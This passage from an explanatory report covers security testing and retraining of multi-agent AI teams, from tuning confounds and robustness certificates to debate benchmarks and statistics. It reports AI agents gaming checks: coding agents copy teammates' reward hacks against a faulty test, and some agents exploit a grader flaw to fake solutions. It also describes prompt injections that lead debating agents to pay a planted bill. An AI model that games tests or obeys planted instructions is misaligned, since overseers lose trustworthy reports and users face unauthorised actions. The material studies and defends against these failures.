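These averages don't hold for every task. Parameter sharing helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents are alike and have similar goals. In a simulated running robot from another benchmark, switching GAE off cut the return from about 19,300 to 6,600. When the researchers combined the best settings for each task, the separate gains from Leaky ReLU and switching GAE off did not carry over.

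Choosing the best settings for each task raised normal performance by an average of 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%, without any new defence. These percentages are relative to the improvement from default training over an untrained team. They are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings using the same three measures they reported. Early stopping has the same problem, since it keeps the version with the highest sum of the three measures.

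A separate check with ERNIE, an existing method for training robust teams, is more convincing. The researchers ran ERNIE with the settings they had chosen for ordinary teams. Compared with the default settings, these raised normal performance by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%.

Gains of this size can make a new defence look better than it is. Suppose that under attack an untrained team scores 0, an ordinary team on default settings scores 60, and a team using a new defence scores 75 after weeks of tuning. The defence seems 25% better, but if tuning improved the ordinary team by the study's average of 34.78%, that team would score about 81 and beat the defence. In a fair comparison, researchers give both methods the same number of tuning attempts, choose their settings on one set of disturbances and training runs, and report results on another.

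### Learned attackers and certificates

The attacker in step 3 should train until it stops improving. The firm should train several such attackers, with different starting points and goals, and report the worst result. OpenAI's held-out GPT-Red attacks served a similar purpose.

A learned attacker gives an upper limit on the team's guaranteed return, and a formal certificate gives a lower limit. Suppose the team normally returns 100 and the new attacker cuts this to 40. The guaranteed return is then at most 40. If a certificate proves that no attack within the threat model can push the return below 25, the guaranteed return lies between 25 and 40. Further attacker training can lower the upper limit, and a better proof can raise the lower one. Without a certificate, the firm has no useful lower limit, because there may be a worse attack it hasn't found.

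*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the smoothing described earlier to prove a lower bound on a single agent's total reward that holds for any change to its input up to a given size. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to teams. In each state, it calculates how large a change each agent can tolerate without switching actions. The team's limit is that of its least robust agent, so adding an agent can lower the limit but not raise it. For example, if four drones tolerate changes of 0.20, 0.18, 0.15 and 0.05, the team's limit is 0.05.

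Neither method covers attacks outside the threat model. A certificate against small changes to observations does not apply to a hijacked drone or a forged message, and an attacker trained only to blur camera images will never find those attacks. Both results also apply only to the frozen policies.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that individually protected agents can form an unprotected group. Each language-model agent was designed to keep untrusted data from changing its plan of action, but one agent could pass such data to another as if it were a trusted instruction.

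### A benchmark for debating agents

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that covers much of step 4. It tests debates in which five agents answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. A sixth agent, the orchestrator, then decides. The benchmark has 356 tasks: 200 questions, 56 office tasks that involve files, email and payments, and 100 harmful requests. Six families of attack turn these into 3,958 test cases. Some attacks put malicious text in the task itself, in external content such as an email, in the documents that agents search, or in the descriptions of their tools. Others take over some of the debaters or the orchestrator.

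Each test pairs a clean run with one that is identical except for the attack. When the attacker wants a wrong answer, the attack success rate counts only tasks that the team got right in the clean run, so ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks. The benchmark also divides the team's rate by a single agent's rate under the same attack. A ratio below 1 means that debate weakened the attack, and a ratio above 1 means that debate strengthened it.

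Debate weakened some attacks and amplified others. When the attacker planted false documents to cause wrong answers, the ratio was 0.74. On the office tasks, debate amplified the effects of malicious outside content in 11 of 12 comparisons. In one case, the user asked only for a change of address, but a planted instruction led the agents to read a bill. A single agent working alone read the bill and ignored it. In the debate, two of the five agents first proposed paying it, the other three then agreed, and the orchestrator paid it.

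The benchmark also varies the number of compromised debaters. These results are for GPT-4o, with attackers who want a wrong answer.

| Behaviour of the compromised agents | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All push the same wrong answer | 14.81% | 16.98% | 28.30% |
| Each picks its own wrong answer | 7.55% | 11.32% | 11.32% |

When most of the agents lied, the attack succeeded less than a third of the time, because the orchestrator weighed the evidence instead of counting votes. Compromising the orchestrator worked every time. With three colluding agents, the attack success rate was 6.90% for GPT-5 and 3.28% for GPT-6 Astra. The percentages imply that each of the three models' rates is based on only 53 to 61 questions, so GPT-6 Astra's rate represents two wrong answers.

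When three compromised agents sent different answers to different teammates, only 5.66% of answers became wrong, but unauthorised reads or writes occurred in 74% of tasks. The 74% figure may overstate the attack's effect because it counts every unauthorised action in the attacked run, including any that also occur in the clean run. In one example, the orchestrator had only saved its answer to a file that nobody had asked for.

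Another way of combining answers can be much more fragile. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), existing systems with two honest agents and three adversarial ones scored as low as 19.6% on a four-option multiple-choice test, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

The most dangerous role also depends on what the attacker wants. In CAMEL running GPT-4o, An and colleagues found that the most damaging agent to compromise was the critic for hijacking, the agent that specifies the task for disrupting the work, and the assistant for stealing information. When they kept a team's layout fixed and changed only the agents' role descriptions, one attack went from almost always succeeding to mostly failing. A firm therefore has to test its own roles and layout, and can't rely on results from another team with the same layout.

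Published attack success rates are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues found that 13 of the 44 evaluations calculated such a rate, but they defined attempts and successes differently. For example, a 60% success rate per message represents a very different risk from a 60% success rate per task.

### Recovery and leakage

For software agents, recovery involves more than removing the attacker. If a compromised agent has written a false refund rule into the team's shared notes, the others may follow it long after the firm disconnects that agent. The recovery test should therefore remove the attacker, leave the notes, plans and permissions as the attack left them, and measure how well the team recovers. This applies the resilience measure to software. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less directly than they test prevention and containment.

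Leakage tests have to cover a team's shared memory and the messages between its agents, as well as its final outputs. *AgentLeak* (2026) ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business with five language models. Final outputs leaked private information in 27.2% of cases for teams and 43.2% for single agents, so someone who read only the outputs would have judged the teams more private. The teams' figure rose to 68.9% when shared memory and messages between agents were included. How much this internal leakage matters depends on who can read the messages. If a team's agents belong to different companies, every message to another company's agent already discloses its contents to that company.

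### How many runs are enough

Suppose the firm runs 300 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The firm can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, after n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

A success rate of 1% offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99^100), and about a 95% chance in 300. To keep the chance of any success in 100 tries below 5%, the firm would need a success rate of about 0.05% per try. Demonstrating that rate with the same confidence would take about 5,800 test runs without a successful attack.

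Both calculations assume independent runs. If the 300 tests are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the scenario alone decides the outcome, the firm has only 30 independent results. The failure rate could then be as high as 9.5%. Agents that keep memories between runs also make the runs dependent, so the firm should reset the team before each one. Within a run, one agent's mistake becomes another agent's input, so 300 messages in one conversation count as one test.

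Shared models create a similar problem. If three inspectors each miss 1% of attacks independently, all three miss the same attack one time in a million. If they are copies of one model and miss the same attacks, all three still miss 1%. Yang and colleagues warn that agreement between agents with shared models, prompts or sources can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries if the tries are independent. If the 1% instead means that the attack always works on one version of the model in a hundred and never on the others, 100 tries against one version have only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than 63%.

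The results of the 300 runs also don't apply to the next team the firm trains, because training with the same settings but different random numbers can produce a weaker team. A firm that will deploy one particular team should spend most of its tests on that team. To judge the training method, it needs to train and test several teams separately, which is expensive. If five separately trained teams all pass, the firm can be 95% confident only that no more than 45% of training runs produce a team that fails. Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 training runs without a failure, which may be affordable for small control policies but probably not for large language models.

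## Keeping defences working when agents change one another's behaviour

An acceptance test evaluates a team of agents at one point in time, but most teams keep changing. Agents keep learning, read each other's work and receive new models from their developers. Each change alters the conditions that the other agents learned to handle, so a defence can stop working without anyone attacking it.

### When training goes in circles

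Matching pennies is a simple game in which training may never settle. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If the players take turns switching to the best reply to the other's last choice, they never stop switching.

| Change | Player 1 | Player 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Heads | Heads | Player 1 |
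| Player 2 switches | Heads | Tails | Player 2 |
| Player 1 switches | Tails | Tails | Player 1 |
| Player 2 switches | Tails | Heads | Player 2 |
| Player 1 switches | Heads | Heads | Player 1 |

After four changes they are back where they started. The drone and the jammer cycled between the northern and southern routes for the same reason.

Over the whole cycle, each player shows heads half the time, which matches the game's only equilibrium, tossing a fair coin. For two players with opposite interests, many learning methods guarantee that the average of their past policies approaches an equilibrium, but the latest policy may not. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that a common family of methods keeps returning close to its starting point in games like this one. To benefit from averaging, the firm would have to store old versions of the drone's policy and draw one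 at random for each flight. If it deploys only the newest version, a jammer that knows this version can win every time. Averaging can fail when the game changes on a regular cycle, as delivery traffic does between day and night. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that the average policies may then not approach the equilibrium, even if it stays the same.

A stronger guarantee applies to the policies the players are currently using. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves that the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4) after t rounds, when neither player sees the other's actions. Halving the distance therefore takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with more than 500 times under the best earlier result of this kind. The result requires both players to use the same algorithm and every state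 to stay reachable whatever they do. The bound also starts so high that, with four actions per player and a discount factor of 0.99, it becomes informative only after about 40 trillion rounds, even ignoring its constants and logarithmic factors.

Opponent pools, like the population of attackers described earlier, deal with cycling by continuing to train agents against old opponents. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020), agents that always faced the latest opponent in a version of rock-paper-scissors cycled, while agents that drew opponents evenly from the full history did not. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a pool converges to an equilibrium if each new member is an exact best reply and the table of match-ups is solved exactly. Trained neural networks only approximate best replies.

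Even with exact replies, a pool can take very long to converge. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers rules that choose the next opponent using only results from within the pool. It shows that for every such rule, there is a game in which the pool either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every possible strategy first. One such game has 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses three of them. The pool needs at least 99 additions, while a rule with full knowledge of the game would need at most five.

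The remaining option is to train the two sides at different speeds, as in the training loop described earlier. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that this avoids cycles and reaches an equilibrium if both players keep exploring. But *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) points out that only the slow learner is sure to end up with a policy close to equilibrium, which is another reason to make the defender the slow side.

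These guarantees apply to two players with opposite interests. A team with a single controller can count as one player against an attacker, but four drones that learn separately can't. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) states that the guarantees for opponent pools do not hold beyond the two-player case.

### Ten agents, ten million combinations

Ten agents with five actions each have 5^10 = 9,765,625 joint actions. If learning requires trying each one in every state, a defence that is practical for two drones would need too many trials for ten.

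Research on robust Markov games has made the most progress on this problem. In these games, each agent maximises its worst return across all environments within a chosen distance of the one it trained in, called the uncertainty set. In *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) show why robustness matters with a game between a fisherman and a patrol. The ordinary equilibrium leads to no punishments when one parameter of the environment is 0.051, but the fisherman loses his licence when it is 0.049. The robust equilibrium is the same in both cases.

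Their algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to the product of the agents' action counts. Their lower bound contains only the largest single count, so for ten agents with five actions each, these terms differ by a factor of almost two million. A later paper by Shi, Gai and colleagues, *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), replaces the product with the sum, which is 50 in this example. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) credits Jiao and Li with a sharper bound that also uses the sum.

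The table compares the three bounds for ten-step episodes with returns between 0 and 10 and an accuracy of 1. It leaves out constants, logarithms, the number of states and a factor between 1 and 10 that all three share.

| Bound | Four drones, four actions each | Ten agents, five actions each |
|---|---|---|
| H³ × product of actions / ε² | 256,000 | 9.8 billion |
| H⁶ × sum of actions / ε⁴ | 16 million | 50 million |
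| H³ × sum of actions / ε² | 16,000 | 50,000 |

For the firm's four drones, the bound in the second row is worse than the one it was meant to improve on. It also grows faster than the others as the accuracy requirement tightens. An accuracy of 0.1 would multiply it by 10,000 and the others by 100, which would remove most of its advantage even for ten agents.

The savings depend on a different uncertainty set, so the bounds don't apply to exactly the same problem. In the older model, the environment can change separately for every joint action. In the model of Shi, Gai and colleagues, a drone first averages over what the other drones usually do, then considers the worst change for each of its own actions. For example, it estimates how badly flying through the gap could turn out given how often the others are there, instead of considering each combination of their moves separately. The drones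 also have to accept a coarse correlated equilibrium, the kind of shared plan described earlier, because learning a Nash equilibrium can take exponentially many samples. They also need a simulator that can produce any situation on request.

Learning without a simulator is harder. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, describe games in which the worst case leads to states that never occur in ordinary operation. A drone that never meets a storm can't learn to handle one, so its total losses grow with every episode whatever algorithm it uses. They also prove that, even without this problem, total regret grows at least in proportion to the square root of the product of the number of episodes and the number of joint actions. For ten agents with about ten million joint actions, ignoring constants,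 average regret stays above 1 per episode until about ten million episodes have passed.

*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) avoids the product in a similar setting by letting the agents train in disturbed versions of the environment and using the newer uncertainty sets. It also replaces the table of states with d features per agent, so the method can handle infinitely many states. With a simulator, the bound on the number of samples is H⁹d³/ε⁴, which is eight trillion for ten steps (H), 20 features (d) and an accuracy (ε) of 1.

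All this work protects against changes in the environment. A hijacked drone can change what happens next by far more than a small uncertainty set covers, and a set large enough to include those changes would make the team very cautious.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can change one another's behaviour without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with one incorrect visible test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In teams, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the experiments concern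 imitation between deployed agents rather than reinforcement-learning updates.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In live teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But a problem that tempts one agent to cheat might tempt its teammates too, so Vaid also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. Adding one accepted cheat to a record with none raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the main model and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

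Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not prevent it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then read the record still cheated. A rejected cheat still gives agents code that passes the test, while every honest solution in the record fails it.

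Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after that to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. In a separate test with small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did if the record had accepted the cheat before the warning.

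It is less clear how long the habit lasts. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't.

Cheating that one agent learns through reinforcement learning can spread to other agents that see its work. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave small models documents about how a flawed test program worked, then trained them on coding tasks graded by that program until they learned to fool it. They then gave models from other developers between three and ten of the trained models' solutions to other tasks as examples. With examples from a trained Qwen model, Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the trick in 69% to 77% of its submissions, Claude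 Opus 4.7 in 52% to 85%, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. However, when GPT-5.5 failed at first and could revise its code, it cheated in 15% of those cases with three examples and 25% with ten, which would be missed if only first attempts were tested.

Causes are harder to separate outside controlled experiments. Google DeepMind researchers, quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026), watched 100 agents work on 71 mathematical problems. The agents had solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the exploit had spread through their shared library, and they had "solved" the other 34. OpenAI agents have also picked up exploits from each other on a message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Redwood Research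 suggests that training models to work as subagents may teach them to copy their peers in general. If this hypothesis is right, reinforcement learning would also make agents more susceptible to one another's influence.

### Counting contacts

A defence that works in a small group of agents can fail in a larger one if each agent's work reaches more of the others. Suppose each cheating agent shows its work to five others, and each of them copies the cheating with probability 0.3. One case then leads to 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 new ones on average, and the cheating spreads. Training that cuts the probability to 0.1 lowers this average to 0.5, and the cheating dies out. But if each agent then shows its work to twelve others, the average rises to 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 and the cheating spreads again, even though each agent that sees it is no more likely to copy it.

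The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that every contact is new and independent. In a tightly knit group, contacts overlap, so the spread should be slower. Vaid found 26% cheating in clustered networks and 34% in random ones, but the experiment was too small to be sure of the difference.

For coding agents that learn from shared solutions, Hu and colleagues derive a similar number:

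R = kθ/u.

Here k is the number of solutions an agent reads, θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is its success rate when none is. Cheating grows from a low level if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. With k = 5, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.8, R is 0.63. If u falls to 0.3 on harder tasks, R rises to 1.67. Honest successes dilute the cheats, so the same agents can cheat less over time on easy tasks but more on hard ones. Hu and colleagues saw this in experiments, where cheating mostly faded over chains of agents on the full set of tasks but persisted or grew in several chains on hard ones.

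A verifier that checks solutions before agents share them also changes R. If it blocks 90% of cheats and 20% of genuine solutions, R falls from 1.67 to 1.67 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.21. But a verifier that blocks a larger share of genuine solutions than of cheats makes the problem worse. For example, if it blocks 30% of cheats and 40% of genuine solutions, R rises to 1.94. In the experiments, verifiers blocked most cheats, but even the best ones rejected some genuine solutions.

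The contagion rates in the AdvEvo-MARL tests count every agent that behaves unsafely, not how many others each unsafe agent influences, so they can't be used directly in these formulas.

### Learners that steer other learners

An attacker can also exploit the way an agent learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of the small language model Gemma 2 2B to play simple games against each other. One copy, the learner, updated its weights after every 20-round episode and treated its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and received a running count of past outcomes. Its reward covered all five episodes, so it could benefit from play that changed what the learner did next.

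In matching pennies, two ordinary learners averaged close to 0 points per round. The shaper averaged 0.99 and its opponent −0.99, so the shaper won almost every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up betraying each other for 1 point each, while the shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. The shaper cooperated at first, which kept its opponent cooperating, and then gradually stopped.

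The same method can help both players. In a game where two hunters do best by cooperating, it raised each player's average reward from 1.30 to 3.96. The study shows that an attacker needs no access to the learner's weights or training data. However, it tested only one small model in two-choice games, with no conversation between the players, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a refund agent that reads emails.

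In matching pennies, a player that had stopped learning and chose heads or tails with equal probability would have averaged 0 whatever the shaper did. Freezing a policy therefore removes one weakness, but freezing an exploitable policy also gives the attacker a fixed target, which makes attacks easier to learn.

### An update that undoes a defence

Updating one agent can lead another to stop doing what protected the team. In the earlier payoff table, the two drones earn 6 when both do B, and at least 5 if an attacker takes over agent 2. Suppose the firm installs a new version of agent 2 that does A to save battery power, and the return drops to 5. Agent 1 is still learning, so it switches to A, which now earns 10. The update looks like a success because the team's return has risen from 6 to 10, but an attacker who takes over agent 2 can now cut it to 0.

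Such changes are easy to overlook in software agents. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that merging separately tested add-ons to a model can invalidate the assumptions under which each was safe. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) adds that updates reach different agents at different times, so a group may run for a while with a combination of versions that nobody tested.

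The behaviour of a group with models from several developers can change even if no model does, because owners keep the agents that perform best. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated this with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three games about shared resources. When agents imitated high earners, large groups ended up mostly selfish and earned little in all three games. With groups of four, competition between groups preserved some cooperation in two of the games.

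*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested five production models in a game where a group must raise enough money to avoid a loss. Imitation within a single group favoured the agent that paid least, and the group succeeded less often. In a larger population that mixed at random, imitation favoured agents that paid exactly their fair share when the risk was moderate or high. The outcome therefore depends on which agents are compared with each other. A firm that replaces its weakest agents with copies of its top earners selects agents in the same way, possibly without noticing. Cheats can benefit too. Hu and colleagues found that several coordinating agents gave more work to coding agents that had learned to fool the tests.

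### A retraining procedure

The firm can't stop every change, but it can make changes visible and reversible.

1. Log the version of every agent's weights, prompt, tools and memory, along with who read whose work and which checks accepted it. Record return, safety cost and leakage separately. The log will contain private data and needs protection of its own.
2. Retest the whole group after any change to one member, including a supplier's model update, and after adding members or connections. Also retest when results suddenly improve, as they did when DeepMind's agents "solved" 34 problems in 27 minutes.
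3. Repeat the acceptance test with a newly trained attacker, and replay past incidents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends building a permanent set of tests from such failures.
4. Release the update in stages, with limits that trigger an automatic return to the old version. During the release, old and new versions work side by side. Four drones with two versions each can form 14 mixed teams, so the firm should test the mixtures it will actually use.
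5. Freeze learning and close the shared record to new entries when cheating spreads or an opponent seems to be steering an agent. Keep the freeze short if the frozen policy is exploitable.
6. Roll back the group as a whole, including its memory and shared record. The agents in Vaid's experiments cheated with unchanged weights, so restoring old weights would not have helped. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) warns that an upgrade can itself break the ability to roll back, so the firm should rehearse this before the release.
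7. Retrain against both the new attack and the old attackers. If the firm reuses the same customers' records, it must add the new privacy loss to the old.

Stronger checks slow down useful updates, so the survey suggests strict rules for agents with powerful tools and looser ones for agents that only read. The delay is probably worth it for a refund agent.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Experiments support testing the group as a whole, training a new attacker, and warning agents before a check accepts a cheat. Replaying past incidents protects less well, because teams readily overfit to attacks they have seen. Staged release is standard for ordinary software but largely untested for agents that learn from each other. None of the experiments described here shows how large a change in return should trigger a retest, or how long a freeze should last. Estimating R for a real team would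 require planting cheats in its shared record, ideally in a copy of the system. Vaid also leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops it from spreading. This deletion is the most important part of the rollback when the weights haven't changed.
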